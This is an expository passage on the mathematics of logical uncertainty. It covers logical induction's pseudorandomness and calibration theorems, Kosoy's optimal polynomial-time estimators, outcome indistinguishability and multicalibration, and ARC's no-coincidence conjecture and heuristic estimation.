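Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. If no such weighting can pick out a subsequence where 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten, the price on day n approaches 10%. The price of each individual sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once there has been time to compute the digit.

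Because the tests can use prices, the definition is relative to a particular reasoner. For example, a weighting can select the days when Pₙ(φₙ) is above 0.5, with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 at a price of 0.50 to 1 at 0.51. It can also use the prices of other sentences. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, considers two sequences that are hard to decide but usually agree. If a reasoner prices the second sequence well, a weighting can use those prices to select true sentences from the first. The first sequence is then not pseudorandom for this reasoner, though it may be for another whose prices contain less information. In cryptography, the class of tests does not depend on who is making the predictions.

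The 2015 definition fixed a rate of convergence, with a single constant c for all selecting programs. The 2016 definition has no rate, so the frequency under each weighting may approach p arbitrarily slowly. Suppose that, for large n, sentence n behaves like a coin flip with probability 0.1 + 1/log n of being true. The frequency falls to 0.1 too slowly for the sequence to be an irreducible pattern, but the sequence can still be pseudorandom with frequency 0.1. Dropping the rate also makes it easier to show that real coin flips are pseudorandom. If flip n is not visible to the market by day n, a law of large numbers applies to each weighting separately, and no common bound is necessary because there are only countably many weightings.

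Like the 2015 definition, this one tests only frequencies, so Ville's objection still applies. It also covers only sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier argument that no algorithm can always find the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences in a sequence that also contains undecidable ones.

### The trader in the proof

The proof assumes that the price fails to converge to p and constructs a trader that exploits the error. Suppose that, for some ε > 0, the price of φₙ is below p − ε on infinitely many days. (If it is instead above p + ε infinitely often, a similar trader sells.) On day n the trader does the following:

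1. It adds up its shares in sentences that may still be unsettled and subtracts the total from 1. The result, βₙ, is the most it may buy.
2. If the price of φₙ is p − ε/2 or more, it buys nothing. If the price is p − ε or less, it buys βₙ shares. In between, it buys a proportionate part of βₙ, which keeps the order continuous.

Checking whether the published proofs settle an old sentence may take too long. The trader therefore limits each check to n steps and treats the sentence as unsettled if the check doesn't finish. This can delay a purchase, but the trader never holds more than one unresolved share.

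The total number of shares the trader buys, S, grows without limit. If it did not, purchases after some day would total less than half a share. But once the earlier sentences had settled, the trader would be able to buy more than half a share, and would do so the next time the price fell below p − ε, which is a contradiction.

The trader's purchases are therefore a divergent weighting, and they depend continuously on the prices. This makes them one of the tests in the definition, so the fraction of its shares that are in true sentences must approach p. For large enough n:

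- The shares have cost at most (p − ε/2) · S.
- At least (p − ε/4) · S of them are in true sentences.
- At most one share is unresolved, so the worst possible valuation is at most 1 lower.

The trader's net worth is then at least (ε/4) · S − 1, which grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

Suppose p = 0.10, the price stays at 0.06, and ε = 0.03. After buying 1,000 shares, the trader has paid 60 and can expect to receive about 100, a profit of about 40. The bound in the proof guarantees only 0.0075 × 1,000 − 1 = 6.5, and only once n is large enough. It is lower because it allows for a price of up to 0.085 and a frequency as low as 0.0925.

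Limiting the trader to one unresolved share serves the same purpose as the independent subsequences in the April paper, and it is just as slow. Suppose sentence n takes until day 2ⁿ to settle. A trader that buys its first share on day 2 makes its next three purchases on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and its fifth on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The proof works because the trader never stops buying, however far apart its purchases are.

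The same theorem shows that a logical inductor learns provable patterns. If every φₙ is a theorem, every tᵢ is 1, so no test can find a subsequence with a different frequency. The sequence therefore counts as pseudorandom with frequency 1 under any weighting, and the inductor's prices for these sentences must converge to 1. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms are too weak to prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input still proves that case. A logical inductor learns to give "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" a probability near 1 by day n, even if the run finishes much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

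### Frequencies and calibration

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The fourth is that, without better information, a sentence should get a probability that matches how often similar sentences are true. The fifth is calibration, which means that sentences given a probability near p are true about a fraction p of the time.

These two properties are easy to confuse, but the first concerns what prices a given set of sentences should have, while calibration concerns how often sentences with a given price are true. If sentences are alternately true and false, a reasoner that gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern. A reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can even improve its calibration dishonestly, by giving 80% to statements it is sure are true.

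The calibration theorem applies to an efficiently generated sequence of decidable sentences φₙ, on the days when the price of φₙ is between a and b. Days when the price is near either end of this range get partial weight, which keeps the selection continuous. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted frequency of truth on these days either converges to a value between a and b or comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. A stronger theorem covers every weighting that has infinite total weight and depends continuously on the prices. If the weighted average difference between price and truth converges, its limit is 0.

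The exception for frequencies that don't converge is necessary. The paper's example is a sequence called "clusters", which turns the repeated coins into statements about pi. The first sentence is the claim that a certain distant digit is even, the next ten all make this claim about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every sentence 50%. But if the first three digits are odd and the fourth is even, 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90%. If the fifth digit is odd, only 9% of the first 11,111 are true. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, even though it gave the right probabilities throughout.

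The frequency of truth in this sequence does not converge, so the sequence is not pseudorandom under the first definition. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restrict the tests to patient weightings. For a chosen function f with f(n) > n, a weighting is f-patient if the total weight it places between days n and f(n) never exceeds some constant. With f(n) = 10n, the interval starting at a cluster's first sentence covers the whole cluster, so the cluster's total weight cannot exceed that constant, however many sentences it contains. The weighted frequency is then close to an average over digits, and it converges to one half if the digits are unpredictable.

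With fewer tests to pass, more sequences count as pseudorandom, which makes the theorem stronger. The theorem also allows the right probability, pₙ, to change from day to day. If, for some f, the weighted average of pₙ − tₙ tends to 0 under every patient weighting, then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ tends to 0. A logical inductor therefore learns to give the clusters a probability of 50%.

A similar restriction restores calibration. The average difference between price and truth value converges to 0 on any selection of predictions sparse enough that a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the next selected prediction.

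### Sentences about their own price

A logical inductor is computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price is below 0.8, χₙ is true and its shares are worth 1; otherwise they are worth nothing. A trader that could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other price would leave the market with no stable price.

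Continuity rules out this trader. If a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once, and the algorithm relies on it to find its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8. The price gets so close that traders cannot tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

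The restriction matters equally for the definition of pseudorandomness. A test that selected χₙ exactly when its price was below 0.8 would select only true sentences. A continuous weighting has to change gradually around 0.8, so it cannot make this sharp cut. The proportion of true sentences in the sequence therefore keeps returning close to 80%, as it would for flips of a biased coin, even though the price determines whether each sentence is true. A program with enough time to compute the price precisely could determine after day n whether χₙ is true.

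The inductor's estimates of its own prices have the same limited precision. It learns to give a probability near 1 to true statements such as "the price of φₙ today is between 0.6 and 0.7", and near 0 to false ones, as long as the price isn't too close to either end of the range. The required distance from the ends can shrink towards 0 over time, but it never reaches 0.

### Limits of the theorems

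The result about pi depends on an unproved assumption. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that nobody had proved pi to be normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit occurs a tenth of the time. Even a proof of normality would not be enough, because the positions Ack(n, n) are so sparse that their digits could all be 7s without affecting the overall frequency. The theorem also requires the right frequency under every weighting.

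The theorems also give no date by which the prices become reasonable. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so one could set every price to 0 for the first billion days and all the results about limits would still hold.

For proved sentences there is a stronger negative result. Suppose that a computable function f(φ, ε) gave, for every provable φ, a day after which its price stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

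- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, another theorem in the paper shows that its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide provability, which no program can do for axioms strong enough to describe computations. The function f is therefore uncomputable for every logical inductor.

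Single conjectures are a further difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with mathematicians' uncertainty about conjectures supported by "quite a bit of evidence", such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The criterion guarantees that the price of such a sentence converges, and that the limit is 1 if the axioms prove the sentence, but it does not determine what the price should be on any particular day before the proof appears.

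## Polynomial-time estimators and later work on efficient tests, 2015 to 2026

A bet on the twin prime conjecture may never pay out, which is one reason it is hard to price today. While Garrabrant's group worked on sentences of logic, Vanessa Kosoy developed an approach at MIRI that leaves such bets out. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) contrasts checking whether 7,614,829 is prime, which can be done in a time known in advance, with settling whether an odd perfect number exists, which would take nobody knows how long. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. A search could find an odd one but could never show that none exists, and accepting a proof instead means trusting that the axioms are consistent.

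In Kosoy's example, 7614829 is the number on a passing car's licence plate, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that it is composite. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers near N are prime, or 0.063 here. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24%. (Kosoy rounds the first factor to 0.06 and gets 22%.) At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the estimate favours taking it. The bet loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

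With more time, one can divide the number by every prime below 100, which finds no factor and raises the probability that it is prime to about 52%. Continuing as far as 271 finds a factor, and the probability drops to 0. The right probability therefore depends on the time available as well as on the number.

### Optimal estimators

Kosoy's theory replaces the sequence of sentences with a probability distribution over questions for each size k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P reads x and outputs a number, in time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over the questions of size k. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

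error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε is negligible in the cryptographic sense. Squared error suits this purpose because someone who believes that an answer is yes with probability 30% expects the smallest error from reporting 30%.

(The prime example doesn't strictly fit, since a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. Kosoy suggests handling it by restricting estimators to a smaller class of computations.)

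A second definition, closer to cryptography, requires the average of (P(x) − f(x)) · S(x) to be negligible for every efficient test S with bounded values, where S may also use P(x). This means no efficient test can detect where the estimates are too high or too low.

The two definitions are nearly equivalent. Suppose that no efficient estimator has an average squared error more than ε below P's, and that the product of P's mistakes with some efficient test S, whose values lie between −1 and 1, averages c. Replacing P by P − cS reduces the average squared error by at least 2c² − c² = c², so c is at most √ε, which is negligible if ε is. Computing the corrected estimator requires a rough value of c at each size k. Kosoy therefore gives the algorithms a short *advice string*, which they don't have to compute and which depends on k but not on the question.

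In the other direction, let Q be any competing estimator. Its error equals the error of P, plus the average of (Q − P)², plus twice the average of (Q − P)(P − f). The last average is negligible because Q − P is an efficient test, so the error of Q cannot be noticeably smaller than that of P.

These estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Estimates for two mutually exclusive answers add, and those for independent answers multiply under suitable conditions. The estimators are also calibrated. If a share α of the questions get estimates between a and b, the fraction of these with the answer yes lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α), provided the algorithms may use enough advice. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 for a quarter of the questions and 0.1 for one question in a hundred. The calibration result for logical inductors has an exception for sequences like the clusters of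 repeated digits, where frequencies never converge. Kosoy's theorem has no such exception because it averages over all questions of one size instead of along a sequence.

### Hard-core predicates

In Kosoy's simplest example, a probability of ½ follows from a standard assumption in cryptography. A hard-core predicate of a one-way function g is a bit that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm can guess from g(x) with probability non-negligibly above ½. In a construction by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, the algorithm is given g(x) and a random string y, and must guess whether x has an odd number of 1s in the places where y has a 1. If x = 1011 and y = 0110, x has a 0 and a 1 in those places, so the answer is yes.

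Suppose g never gives the same output for two different inputs. Then g(x) determines x, and a reasoner with unlimited time could work out every answer. Kosoy proves that the constant ½ is nevertheless an optimal estimator.

The constant estimator ½ always has a squared error of ¼. Suppose that an efficient estimator Q had a mean squared error of at most ¼ − δ. One could then guess the bit by saying "yes" with probability Q(x). The chance of a wrong guess is the average distance between Q and the bit, which is at most √(¼ − δ) ≤ ½ − δ, so the guess would be right with probability at least ½ + δ. If δ is not negligible, this contradicts the definition of a hard-core predicate.

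*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out that when yes and no answers are not equally common, looking like a coin with a constant bias is a stronger property than being hard to guess on average. Suppose that 90% of answers are yes, but an efficient test can pick out a tenth of the questions, of which only 60% have the answer yes. "Yes" is still the best guess for every question, so the test does not help anyone guess. But it does show that the constant 0.9 is a poor estimate, because the right figures are 0.6 for this group and about 0.93 for the rest.

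### The Benford test and single questions

In August 2015, *Optimal Predictor Schemes Pass a Benford Test* connected an earlier version of this theory with irreducible patterns. Kosoy calls a problem irreducible with expectation p if the average of (f(x) − p) · A(x) vanishes for every efficient A that outputs 0 or 1. Each A acts as a selection rule, and the answers it selects must average p unless it selects almost nothing. Kosoy proves that a problem is irreducible with expectation p exactly when the constant p, suitably rounded, is an optimal predictor. Any other optimal predictor is then close to p on average.

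The proof gets from yes-or-no selection rules to tests with values anywhere between 0 and 1 by treating a test S as an average, over all thresholds t, of the rules "select x if S(x) is at least t". Kosoy also proves that a version of Garrabrant's irreducible patterns satisfies the new condition. This version lets the selecting programs flip coins and replaces the single time limit T(N) with all time limits that differ from it by a polynomial.

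The theory gives a different answer for the digits of pi. Suppose for each k there is only one question, whether the Ack(k, k)th digit is a 7. The estimators "always 0" and "always 1" are both efficient, and at every k one of them has no error. An optimal estimator must be nearly as good as both at every k, so it must be almost exactly right every time. The constant 10% fails, with an error of 0.81 whenever the digit is a 7. If no efficient algorithm can compute these digits, no optimal estimator without advice exists. An estimator with advice can be optimal, but only because the advice string may contain the answer.

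Kosoy uses a general form of this argument to rule out optimal estimators for certain problems. The 2015 and 2016 definitions avoid the argument by averaging along the sequence, as they were designed to. For single sequences, Kosoy points to Lutz's theory based on efficiently computable martingales, a type of betting strategy, and leaves the comparison to future work.

### When optimal estimators exist

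Proving that a particular estimator is optimal requires proving that no efficient algorithm beats it, which usually takes an unproved assumption. Kosoy gives two general existence theorems that avoid such assumptions. Both add a time budget t as a second parameter and require the excess error to be small only on average over budgets.

The first theorem covers every problem of this kind, provided that the estimator may use advice of logarithmic length. The advice is the best program up to a certain length that runs in time t. Allowing polynomially more time, say t², rarely helps much. The constant estimate ½ already has an error of only ¼, so if the time limit is squared repeatedly, at most 25 of the squarings can reduce the error by 0.01 or more. For most time limits in this sequence, the best program is therefore nearly as good as the best program allowed the next limit. However, the advice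 may require a great deal of computation to find, or even be uncomputable.

The second theorem removes the need for extra advice if the problem is *samplable*, meaning one can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The hard-core predicate is samplable because anyone can pick x and y and compute both the question and the answer, although computing the answer from the question alone is hard. Kosoy's estimator generates a batch of solved examples, tries every program up to length l on them, and answers the new question with the program that had the smallest squared error. With l = 20, it would try about two million programs on 160,000 examples.

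### Outcome indistinguishability

A similar condition appears in research on predictions about people. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means for an algorithm to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, when that patient will either survive or not. Their answer uses distinguishers, each of which sees a patient's file and an outcome that is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every distinguisher in a chosen class accepts the two kinds of sample at rates within ε of each other.

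A line of algebra connects this with Kosoy's second definition. Let D(x, 1) and D(x, 0) be the probabilities that a distinguisher accepts x with outcome 1 and with outcome 0. The difference between its two acceptance rates is the average of

(f(x) − P(x)) · (D(x, 1) − D(x, 0)).

The second factor is an efficient test with values between −1 and 1. P's mistakes are uncorrelated with every efficient test if and only if no efficient distinguisher can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Kosoy's condition is therefore a form of computational indistinguishability, unlike either of the definitions by Garrabrant's group. Ville's objection does not apply, because the distinguisher receives one outcome at a time and cannot check whether a long sequence leans to one side.

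Dwork and colleagues cite cryptography, the theory of forecasting and work on algorithmic fairness, but nothing by MIRI, so they appear to have reached the idea independently. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also traces the idea to fairness research, particularly *multicalibration*. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in a large collection. For example, among patients over 60 who are given a 30% chance of survival, about 30% must survive, and the same must hold for other groups, such as smokers and women under 40.

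Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for distinguishers:

1. The distinguisher sees only the person and the outcome.
2. It also sees the prediction for that person.
3. It can ask for the predictions for any other people.
4. It can read the predictor's code.

The second level is equivalent to multicalibration, for a collection of groups about as complex as the distinguishers.

To construct a predictor, one starts with any guess, such as ½ for everyone, and corrects it as long as some distinguisher has an advantage above ε. Each correction shifts the predictions in the direction the distinguisher indicates, which reduces their mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε². The calculation is the same as the one with P − cS above. With a starting guess of ½, the initial distance is at most ¼, so for ε = 0.1 the process ends within 25 rounds. At the first two levels,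 the finished predictor is a circuit of size proportional to s/ε², where s is the size of the distinguishers. Kosoy's difficulties with existence do not arise because the predictor may be larger than the tests it has to pass, as in the 2015 algorithm for the Benford test.

The third level requires much more computation from the predictor, because a distinguisher can use some of the predictor's answers to check others. One example is counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. To count the cliques of four points, one can count the triangles among each point's neighbours, add up the results and divide by 4. A distinguisher can therefore check a predictor's answers about four-point cliques by asking it about triangles, then check five-point cliques by asking about four-point ones, and so on. Each check takes little computation, but the predictor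 has to solve every problem in the chain. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if counting large cliques is as hard as researchers believe, no fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time. The weightings in logical induction have some of this power, since they can use the reasoner's prices for other sentences.

### The no-coincidence principle

The results about pi depend on the assumption that its digits have no pattern that an efficient test could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general reason to believe assumptions like this, which is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of pi, there should be a reason for it, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

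*A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits without ever giving two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random permutation each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. The expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

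Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that an efficient program can check it. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
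- for 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

The test here checks a proposed explanation, whereas the earlier definitions tested frequencies. The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. If a verifier existed that never made this mistake, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

None of the work described here proves the conjecture. ARC's first version, about counting triangles in random networks, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. In its post, ARC credits Gowers with the principle and doesn't mention MIRI's work.

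The conjecture depends on cryptographic pseudorandomness for its figure of e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is based on treating a random circuit as a random permutation. Researchers conjecture that efficient tests cannot tell the two apart. Discussing the conjecture, ARC's Jacob Hilton said that if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture. Hilton also allowed for coincidences found by searching for them. Ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur without any special reason. The factor K(W) in the 2015 definition of irreducible patterns similarly allows for longer selecting programs.

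ARC's work on this began with the *presumption of independence*, the practice of treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Filan (2023) discusses ARC's paper on it with co-author Mark Xu and describes the paper's aim as formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. Twin primes are a standard example. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the first estimate that n and n + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². Mathematicians can then revise the estimate using further arguments. For example, if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

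In 2025, as *Competing with sampling* describes, ARC turned to the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's average output better than one can by running the network on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* compares the two approaches on a problem about whole numbers. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling 1,000 numbers gives a typical error of about 0.03. The alternative is to presume that the scores are balanced and uncorrelated, start from an average of 0, and let each computed score change only its own share of the total. If the scores behave like coin flips, this estimate has a typical error of about 0.00003. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total score grows at most slightly faster than it would with coin flips.

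The post calls such presumptions subjective probabilities, the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power. This is close to the idea of logical uncertainty that MIRI started from. By the time of the post, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. It computes each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. The guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, but training gives a network structure that the presumptions may miss. ARC hopes to correct for this with advice that describes the structure, but according to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.
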